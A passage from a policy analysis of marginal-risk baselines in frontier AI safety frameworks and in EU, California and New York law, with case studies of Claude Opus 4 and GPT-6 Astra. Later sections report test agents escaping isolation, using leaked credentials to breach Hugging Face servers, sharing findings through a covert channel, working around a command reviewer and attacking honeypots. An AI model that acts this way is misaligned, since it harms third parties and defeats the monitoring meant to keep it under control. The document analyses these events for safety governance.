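| 50% | 51% for one, 99% for three | 0.078% |
| 50% | 51% each | 0.097% |
| 0% | 99% each | 0.100% |
| 0% | 1% each | 0.100% |

If a rival's safeguards are at 50%, a company could cut its own to 51% and still satisfy the third condition, even though the risk would rise from 0.057% to 0.078%. The condition only prevents a company from becoming the new worst, so all four could do the same, which would raise the risk to 0.097%, almost as high as with no safeguards anywhere.

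The first condition is the stronger constraint in this case, because an increase of 0.021 points ought to count as meaningful. However, OpenAI would judge this itself, with limited knowledge of the rival's safeguards. It could also lower its own safeguards in small steps. Going from 99% to 98% raises the risk by less than 0.001 points, which is easy to call insignificant, but repeated small steps can add up, just as they do against a moving baseline.

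A better first condition would be based on the risk if every developer in the same position made the same change. In the example, either company would compare 0.057% with 0.097%. The condition would still fail when the rival has no safeguards, because the risk is already at its maximum.

The public acknowledgement also helps by giving governments and customers a chance to object before other companies follow. Under the third condition, OpenAI would also have to improve its safeguards if the careless rival did. But OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to restore its old safeguards if the rival withdraws its model. If the rival at 0% withdrew while the other four were still at 1%, the risk would stay at almost exactly 0.10%. An expiry date, after which OpenAI would have to justify the lower level again, would reduce this problem.

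### Models that anyone can download

Subtracting the risk from rivals' models is easiest to defend when those models are downloadable. A rival can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and a government can order it to. Nobody can patch or withdraw published weights, and users can mostly remove the safeguards built into them, so the risk from them is unavoidable for everyone else.

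The current use of "marginal risk" owes much to a debate about such models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that critics of open release often described what a model could do without asking what people could already do. They proposed six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
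2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. When they applied the steps to published studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the research too limited to establish how much risk open models added. This lack of evidence does not show that the added risk is small.

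The framework is more demanding than companies' use of the phrase sometimes is, because an assessor has to examine defences as well as rival tools and acknowledge what is unknown. But its steps apply to one kind of technology at a time and don't address a case where five developers each count the other four as existing risk. The framework was meant to inform a choice about open models in general, where this problem matters less because a government can consider all of them together.

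OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. They compared this version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

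The specially trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with the other open models, it may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The comparison with o3 supports the claim that gpt-oss fell short of the ability level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, which would hold even if no other open models existed. The comparison with open models supports a claim about marginal risk, which depends on DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI having released theirs first. OpenAI's case was stronger for having both. Still, OpenAI monitored the use of o3, and gpt-oss runs without that monitoring, so a lower score doesn't by itself mean a lower risk. The release also added gpt-oss to the baseline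 for the next company that wants to publish its weights.

How much risk a developer can subtract for a closed model depends on how far open (downloadable) models lag behind it. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capabilities. That estimate is more than a year old, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be larger or smaller, for instance because an open model's developer filtered its training data.

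A short gap between closed and downloadable models makes safeguards on any one closed model look less valuable than they are. Suppose attackers succeed 10 times a year with downloadable models and would succeed 40 times a year with a new closed model without safeguards. If a downloadable model catches up after three months, attackers no longer need the closed one, so perfect safeguards on it prevent only 30 × 3/12 = 7.5 successes.

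But the developer will probably have released a better model by then. If a new closed model restores the same gap every three months, safeguards on the four models released in a year prevent 30 successes in total. A developer that assessed each model separately would count 7.5 each time and might decide that the safeguards weren't worth the trouble. The three months also give software makers time to patch flaws and governments time to prepare before the same abilities become available to everyone.

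## What baselines do laws and regulators set?

Developers have mostly chosen their own baselines, but the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that limit this choice a little. All three follow the companies' usual order, in which the developer first judges what a model can do, then considers whether its safeguards are good enough for release. None sets a numerical limit on the risk that remains. The California and New York laws disregard some information that people could get without a general-purpose AI model. The EU has no general baseline, but in several places its rules allow other models to affect a developer's duties.

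### The moving frontier in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

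This definition's baseline moves, because the most advanced models of one year are ordinary a few years later. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance discuss this in a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the guidance. They had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

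That would spare companies far behind the frontier a lot of work, but it could also exempt dangerous models from the rules. Suppose three models can help a novice make a certain weapon this year, and 50 can do so two years from now. Each of the 50 can help as much as the original three, but the danger is no longer specific to the frontier. On the chairs' reading, the company that releases the 51st might have no duty to assess that danger, even if its model had no safeguards.

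### How the EU's Code of Practice counts safeguards

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail how a company can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. The Code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may also build estimates of risk into the tiers.

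The Code requires the company to leave an "appropriate" safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but does not specify how large. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out everything the model could do, and for safeguards that people get around. Suppose a company accepts a yearly risk of up to 0.05%. Its model would pose a risk of 0.4% without safeguards, and the company believes that its safeguards stop 90% of this, which leaves 0.04%. If they stop only 85%, the risk is 0.06%, so a margin of 0.01 percentage points was too small to keep the risk under the limit.

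Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. In principle, this covers training runs and internal uses, which many company policies treat more lightly than release. Each company writes its own definition of "acceptable", but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

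The Code goes further than the two state laws by explicitly requiring companies to compare risk with and without safeguards. In its report to the AI Office, a company must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk "with the model fully elicited". That phrase is somewhat unclear, because a tester can draw out a great deal from a model that still has some safeguards. But the Code also requires companies to give their testers the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and enough resources to find refusals that might artificially lower the scores. The natural reading is therefore that the second figure should be the risk without safeguards.

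Outsiders may not see both figures, because companies only have to publish a summary of the report, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code's rules for testing safeguards cover most of the conditions described earlier for taking credit for them. The more a company's decision depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them, including against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. It must also consider whether each safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective. The Code does not mention the chance that several safeguards fail on the same attack, so a company could follow these rules and still multiply miss rates as if they were independent.

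### The baseline the Code leaves open

The Code requires companies to estimate the risk "stemming from the model". That implies a comparison with a world without the model, but the Code does not specify what else that world contains. It lists market analyses of other models' capabilities as one possible source of information, without stating whether a company may subtract the risk those models pose.

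In the invented example from the first section, the safeguarded model raised the risk by 0.04 percentage points compared with 2021 and by 0.01 points compared with today. If two companies each had such a model, one could report the first figure and the other the second, and both could claim to have followed the Code. The AI Office would then have to work out that the two models were equally dangerous.

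METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a company might fill the gap. METR wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer following the Code, and notes that the Code does not prescribe the tiers it uses. Some tiers use human performance as the baseline. For instance, a model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

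For biological weapons, METR uses rivals' models to make the test stricter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each taken precautions because one of its models might have reached a threshold similar to METR's tier. METR's imaginary developer presumes that its own model has reached the tier if it scores about as well as those models on biology tests, unless better evidence shows otherwise. A rival's dangerous model is then a reason to add safeguards, whereas in a marginal risk analysis it would be a reason to do without them. This is sensible because a company can learn from tests that others have already run without treating the danger as normal.

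### When another model reduces a company's duties

A signatory can skip some of the Code's requirements if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

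To qualify, the new model must

- create no materially different risk scenario,
- score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and
- have no known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

The company can then release the model without outside testing for that risk. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

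The baseline here is usually the company's own earlier model with its safeguards on. A company would not qualify if its new model matched the earlier one's abilities but lacked its filters. The company also could not normally use a rival's closed model as the baseline, because it would need all the information needed for a full assessment, including that model's weights.

Small increases could still add up. Suppose a company treats a rise of two points on a test of dangerous knowledge as minor. Its reference model scores 50, and each of the next five models scores two points higher than the last, ending at 60. If each model can serve as the reference for the next, all five might avoid outside testing. The Code's wording suggests that companies can't chain reference models this way, because a reference model released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and a model that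 used the shortcut has skipped parts of it. An explicit ban on chaining would remove the doubt.

Under the Code, if the reference turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model may stay on the market during that time.

Another provision exempts a model from all of the Code's security duties if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code applies marginal risk reasoning here, where it is easiest to defend. A thief gains nothing by stealing a model if a better one is free, and nobody can withdraw the free one. The exemption applies only to security, so the company still needs filters and other protections against misuse of its product.

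"Inferior" is hard to apply when models have different strengths. Suppose a closed model scores 60 on a general test and 70 in virology, while a downloadable model scores 65 on the general test but only 40 in virology because its developer filtered out dangerous biology. The closed model is inferior in general ability, but someone who wanted help with a virus would have good reason to steal it. The exemption makes sense only if the closed model is weaker in every dangerous area, and the Code does not include that condition.

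The argument about theft also does not apply to escape. The security duties include isolating a model so that it can't copy its own weights elsewhere. A weak model that escapes may do damage of its own, even if people can already download stronger models. The company would still have to keep the risk of losing control acceptable under the rest of the Code, but it would no longer have to take these precautions.

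### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model

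- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight, or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law does not define "materially contribute", and a court might have to settle what it means. The more natural reading is that the model played a real part in what happened, even if a terrorist could have used a rival's unprotected model instead. Another possible test, whether the harm would have happened without the model, would let the developer off in that case.

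The law sets its baseline by excluding the risk from information that a model gives out if the public can find much the same information in a source that is not a foundation model. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, so the term covers most chatbots. A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot, a downloadable model or its own older product gives the same answer.

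This is close to the baseline of today's tools without AI, which seemed the best choice for most misuse thresholds. One difference is that narrow AI tools, such as a program that only predicts protein shapes, may count as ordinary sources because they are not designed for general use.

The exclusion removes publicly available information from the assessment, which is different from measuring uplift. Suppose 10% of novices would succeed at some attack with public sources and 30% would succeed with the model. An uplift trial would measure a difference of 20 percentage points. California's law excludes information found in a textbook but probably still covers a model's tailored advice on why an experiment failed, because no public source contains that advice in a similar form. Once the advice counts, nothing in the definition requires the developer to subtract the 10% who would have succeeded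 anyway. The exclusion hardly matters for autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, since the danger comes from what the model does rather than the information it provides.

AI-written websites create a problem for this baseline, just as they do for uplift trials. If somebody posts a chatbot's dangerous answer online, a later model may repeat it. Read literally, the baseline treats the website as a source other than a foundation model, so the information might be excluded even though it came from one. A better rule would depend on where the information originated, but developers often couldn't find that out.

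California's earlier bill, *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, excluded harms from information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than the very large models it covered. Smaller AI models therefore counted as part of the baseline, which would have risen as they improved. SB 53's exclusion is stricter in that it doesn't count those models. It is also looser, because it doesn't refer to an ordinary person and so may exclude harms from information that is public but hard for a novice to find.

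The table shows how the different wordings apply to information that people can get both from a new model and elsewhere. It also includes OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021.

| Where else the information is available | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | OpenAI's 2021 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular textbook from 2019 | Disregarded | Disregarded | Part of the baseline |
| A website that a person wrote in 2024 | Disregarded | Disregarded | Not part of the baseline |
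| A small general-purpose AI model | Disregarded | Counts as a risk | Not part of the baseline |
| A rival's largest chatbot | Counts as a risk | Counts as a risk | Not part of the baseline |
| A chatbot's answer that someone posted online in 2026 | Probably disregarded | Unclear | Not part of the baseline |

### Does California count safeguards?

SB 53 largely leaves the choice of baseline to the developer. The published framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", how it applies safeguards based on the results of its assessments, and how it reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The law does not require companies to report risk both with and without safeguards, and it does not forbid the release of a model whose remaining risk is high.

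SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It would have required testing that took safeguards into account "as appropriate", which is vague. But developers would also have had to assess what happened when people modified the model, for instance by removing its safeguards.

The most useful rule in SB 53 for choosing a baseline may be its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that its model "adds no significant risk" without disclosing that it had counted only the risk beyond what rivals' models already pose, a reader could easily be misled. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that had not thought about its baseline might have a defence, but naming the baseline would be safer.

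The law also excludes models trained with 10²⁶ or fewer computing operations, although the legislature acknowledged that smaller or less advanced models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks. A state agency must recommend every year whether to update the definitions so that they still cover the frontier. If California raised the computing threshold to keep up with the largest models, older abilities would leave the law's scope without becoming any safer, as happens with the EU's moving definition.

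### New York's move towards California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a major amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

The version the legislature first passed was stricter about residual risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would have had to judge the model as it planned to release it, so working safeguards could have reduced the risk enough to allow deployment. The bill had no exclusion for public information.

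It did have a demanding test for harm done by other people. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable, probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, better security or other safety measures had to have been reasonably able to prevent or mitigate it. The last condition would have made rivals' models relevant again. If a terrorist could have switched to another unprotected chatbot, the developer could argue that better safeguards on its own model would not have prevented the harm.

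The amendment removed both the ban and this test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of "unreasonable risk", which gives a company little idea of where the limit lies, but New York did not set a clearer limit in its place.

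The New York State Senate (2026) bill that made the change adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and its exclusion for public information almost word for word, so the two states have the same baseline. Both require frameworks that cover the same ten topics, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. The bill's sponsor emphasises this difference in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks as identical.

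New York could give those two words a more specific meaning. The amended law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. If that power extends to the content of the frameworks, the regulator could decide that a detailed description of a threshold must name the baseline and specify which safeguards were on. Companies would then have to disclose both, and the state would not have to choose a baseline for them.

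### How OpenAI answers both regimes

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as its safety framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. It uses California's figure of $1 billion in losses and a similar threshold of more than 50 deaths, and organises its tiers around the EU's four specified risks. The tiers have several different baselines:

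| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Public information or search engines, no year | Tools of 2021 | No comparison for new threats |
| Cyberattacks | Public resources, no year | "Existing bottlenecks", no year | No comparison |
| Loss of control | Below expert humans | Similar to an expert human | Better than the best human experts |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | No tiers | No tiers |

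The first two tiers for weapons can overlap because they use different baselines. Suppose a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon was 10% with the tools of 2021, is 18% with today's search engines (which include AI answers), and would be 20% with a new model. The model has a minimal advantage over a search engine, which puts it in tier 1. But it doubles the chance the novice had with 2021 tools, which could put it in tier 2. OpenAI doesn't say which comparison takes priority. The higher tier would be the cautious choice and would fit OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out.

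Neither the EU nor California requires a comparison with 2021. But because California requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, OpenAI's choice of baseline now has some legal force there. If OpenAI made a material change, such as replacing 2021 with the present, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its promise not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high also has some legal force, but would be harder to enforce because OpenAI gives no number for "acceptable" risk.

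OpenAI's approach to manipulation seems to fall short of the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often protects better than testing beforehand. That may well be true, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over weeks. But monitoring is a safeguard, and without capability tiers it is unclear how much danger it has to guard against. The version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more detail than the public summary.

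OpenAI also promises slightly less about updates than the Code requires. A company must send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's abilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The difference could matter if a safeguard weakened while the model's abilities stayed the same, although OpenAI separately promises an update if its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold.

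### Standards and government testers

National standards could set the baseline without a new law. California and New York both require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. OpenAI, for example, cites the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. If a widely used standard specified a baseline, developers would have to explain how they addressed that baseline, though neither state requires them to adopt it.

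Government testers have to make the same choices as companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but enforces no regulation, so its results can inform a release decision but can't block it. In its hacking test of GPT-6 Astra, clearer instructions nearly eliminated attacks on outside targets, which shows how much a result can depend on what the tester leaves in place. The EU's Code requires companies to report how scores vary across versions of a model and across test settings, so the AI Office would receive results both with and without such instructions.

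## How did the baseline affect actual release decisions?

Because the laws leave developers so much room, the baseline that matters is usually the one a company uses when it has a model to release. Anthropic had to choose a baseline for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI had to choose one for GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. Between those decisions, Anthropic began to replace threshold decisions with regular risk reports.

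### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI Safety Levels, the first time it had applied that level to a model. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, at the same time under the second level.

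Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 without safeguards. Novices using the model wrote weapon plans that scored 2.5 times as high as those of novices with only the internet, which was too close to the company's limit of 2.8 to be reassuring.

Anthropic would have had a better argument for leaving Opus 4 on the second level if it had used novices with Sonnet 4 as the baseline, because those with Opus 4 scored only 1.5 times as high. Testing the ordinary version of Opus 4, with its refusals active, might have shown even less uplift. Anthropic could then have released the model without the extra filters and security, relying on refusals that a jailbreak might defeat.

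The comparison with Sonnet 4 is more useful for estimating what the new protections achieved. If the filters on Opus 4 blocked a novice completely, the novice's score would fall from 63% to 25% with no other AI available, but only to 42% if the novice could get past Sonnet 4's refusals. In the second case, the filters would remove 21 points of help instead of 38. Anthropic controlled both models, so it could have removed more help by protecting Sonnet 4 in the same way.

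Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the third level's protections in October 2024, well before it needed them. The plan included access rules, filters, slower monitoring that examines conversations afterwards, a procedure for patching jailbreaks, and a requirement that more than one person authorise access to model weights.

But Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it released Opus 4. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it matters for the risk of theft because an employee with access to the weights doesn't have to break in. The revision weakened the protection Anthropic had to provide without changing the baseline for judging the model's ability.

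The decision also depended on how thoroughly Anthropic had tested the model. In the same October 2024 update, it admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Weak tests make it easier to conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold, so better testing may partly explain the cautious decision on Opus 4.

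### Astra's Critical rating

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It rated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September.

A model reaches this threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Neither criterion involves a comparison with other tools, so the abilities of rival models were irrelevant to the rating.

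Besides breaking into a browser, Astra found and exploited a flaw in a well-defended operating system in less than 12 hours, giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

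OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of "many" systems, although a strict reader could object that one browser and one operating system are not "many" and leave Astra at High. This choice placed more demands on OpenAI, because the Critical threshold requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development, as the framework required, and that OpenAI had told the White House about the delay. "Slow down" is more accurate than "halt" because OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls.

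| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI specified or decided | What it paused or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Began to define stronger security for research | Paused some tool use in research at once, and some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Listed types of control, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and encrypted weights. Required monitoring whenever Astra used tools | Paused Astra work that did not meet the controls |
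| 18 August | Published more detailed rules on isolation and monitoring | Many Astra workloads still paused, and the largest training run on hold |
| 28 August | Put the new requirements in place for the largest run | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Some small experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Published a summary of its Safeguards Report | Began release |

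If the 7 August list counts as the specification, the required halt was over on the day OpenAI announced that a halt might be needed. That list is rather general. For example, it includes "restricted network and tool access" but not how much access remained.

The rules of 18 August are closer to a checkable standard. OpenAI required that breaking through one defence not be enough to reach the internet. It aimed for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

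OpenAI wrote that it had defined these rules over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, but it dated only the extra monitoring for Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the full standard existed on 7 August or whether some work on Astra continued before the standard was in place. The framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but not to publish them, so OpenAI may have complied, but it has not published enough for anyone else to confirm this.

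The two-week training pause was different from the halt. OpenAI attributes the pause, which covered other models as well as Astra, to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer than two weeks, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's rule made safeguards a condition of development. Other companies' rules might not have required any pause for a model with Astra's ability. Under Google's framework, for example, a developer that finds a dangerous ability to help attackers can continue training if its security is adequate.

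### Astra against other baselines

A baseline made of current models would probably have left Astra looking dangerous, though by how much depends on the test.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (attacks using known flaws) | 42.4% | 30.3% | 1.4 |
| Recent browser flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% | 7.1 |
| Irregular's challenges | 38% | 15% | 2.5 |

A rule that required a model to double the score of the company's previous model would have flagged Astra on two of these tests but not on ExploitGym. Adding rivals' models to the baseline changes little, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 30.4% on ExploitGym, almost the same as Sol.

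The ratio of 7.1 is too high because the baseline was too weak. A footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, explains that a limit on the number of steps lowered Sol's score. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces the ratio to 3.4. To measure what a new model adds, a company has to put as much effort into getting good results from the old model as from the new one.

The comparison would also become less alarming with time. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its models showed in the Hugging Face incident. If the baseline moved to include those models, a later model as capable as Astra might add almost nothing, but it would still be Critical under OpenAI's definition.

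Counting safeguards changes the results far more. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that demonstrate a flaw by attacking it). With Daybreak Blue, the looser access that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on networks and systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed release only if the post-mitigation score was medium or below. The standard product might well have passed. The Daybreak Blue version would have been much less likely to pass on test scores, because its main safeguard is limiting who can use it. OpenAI released Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, with the strongest cyber functions restricted. Each version therefore had a different post-mitigation risk, although all shared one Critical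 rating.

OpenAI's public case for release relied on these safeguards and didn't subtract the risk from rivals' models. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to jailbreak earlier models, compared with 59% for Sol, before counting any filters. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and added protections against them. This is good evidence that the safeguards had improved, but OpenAI didn't publish figures for the remaining risk or the most it would have accepted.

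### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's practice of testing cyber abilities with some safeguards off contributed to a real attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models taking the ExploitGym test broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

The models worked as separate agents, each of which had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that had it. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet, and they also used the service as a message board to share what they had found.

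Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They found login credentials that other people had exposed online and used them, along with previously unknown flaws, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. One agent reasoned that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

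An unreleased research model did most of this, and Astra was not involved. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some private test data into a public collection. Customers use Sol with OpenAI's full safeguards, so the model posed a different level of risk in the product than in the laboratory.

OpenAI says that, based on later testing, its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. But in its technical report, OpenAI confirms that the models lacked the cyber safeguards, standard instructions and automatic review of commands that it uses in its products. Even if OpenAI's claim is true, an assessment of research risk can't count any of these measures as protection.

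Suppose a model attempts a serious attack once in every 10,000 runs. Customers run it ten million times, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of the 1,000 attempts, so one gets through. The company also runs it 100,000 times without safeguards for research, and all ten attempts go ahead. Research then accounts for only about 1% of the runs but ten of the 11 attacks, and a report on the product's post-mitigation risk would leave those ten out.

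The technical report has a section on how production safeguards "would have detected" the incident as unsafe, which is a weaker claim than saying they would have prevented it. OpenAI already had some warnings. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test that was using the internal service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

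In the products, automatic review can block a command without waiting for a person, which makes prevention more plausible but not certain. In a separate test, Sol tried to get around a refusal from the reviewer in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by trying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a reviewer that OpenAI had deliberately set up badly.

### Did Sol attack in 56% or 48% of tests?

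After the incident, OpenAI built a test to find out whether a model would do something similar again. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. A decoy like this is called a honeypot. Astra never attacked it. OpenAI has published several different figures for Sol without its production safeguards:

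| Source | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| *Path to Astra*, 1 September | 56% | Attempts to reach the decoys |
| System card, 3 September | 55.4% | Substantial attacks at maximum reasoning effort |
| Launch announcement | 48.2% (48% in the text) | Cases in which Sol overstepped its limits |
| System card, updated test, 22 September | 59.6% and 53.0% | Attempts and successful attacks |

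OpenAI doesn't explain the gap between 56% and 48%. The most likely reason is that the higher figure counts attempts and the lower one counts successes. In the updated test, successes were 6.6 percentage points below attempts, close to the 7.2 points between 55.4% and 48.2%. A different reasoning setting or a separate run could also explain the gap.

Counting attempts measures whether the model would try to break the rules, while counting successes also reflects its skill. Both are useful if the reader knows which is reported. In the updated test, Sol succeeded in about 89% of its attempts (53.0 ÷ 59.6), so limited ability gave little protection.

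OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were nearly impossible to solve honestly, so these figures don't mean that Sol attacks outside systems half the time. Astra's result of zero also covers only two planted services, and Astra did attack outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

The launch announcement compares Astra's 0% with Sol's 48% as evidence of better alignment. This is a fair comparison of the two models with safeguards off. But a customer who switched from Sol to Astra would see risk fall by less than 48 points, because Sol's safeguards should already have been stopping some attacks.

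OpenAI could count how many of Sol's attacks its safeguards would have blocked, because it ran the test with them in "observation-only mode", meaning that they could watch but not intervene. If it published that number beside the attack rate, readers could compare the risk before and after safeguards on the same test and check the claim about preventing the incident. The closest published result is for Astra. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoy, a monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack.

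### Anthropic's reports on risk

Anthropic's previous AI research threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level. If it had, Anthropic's policy would have required a document identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them.

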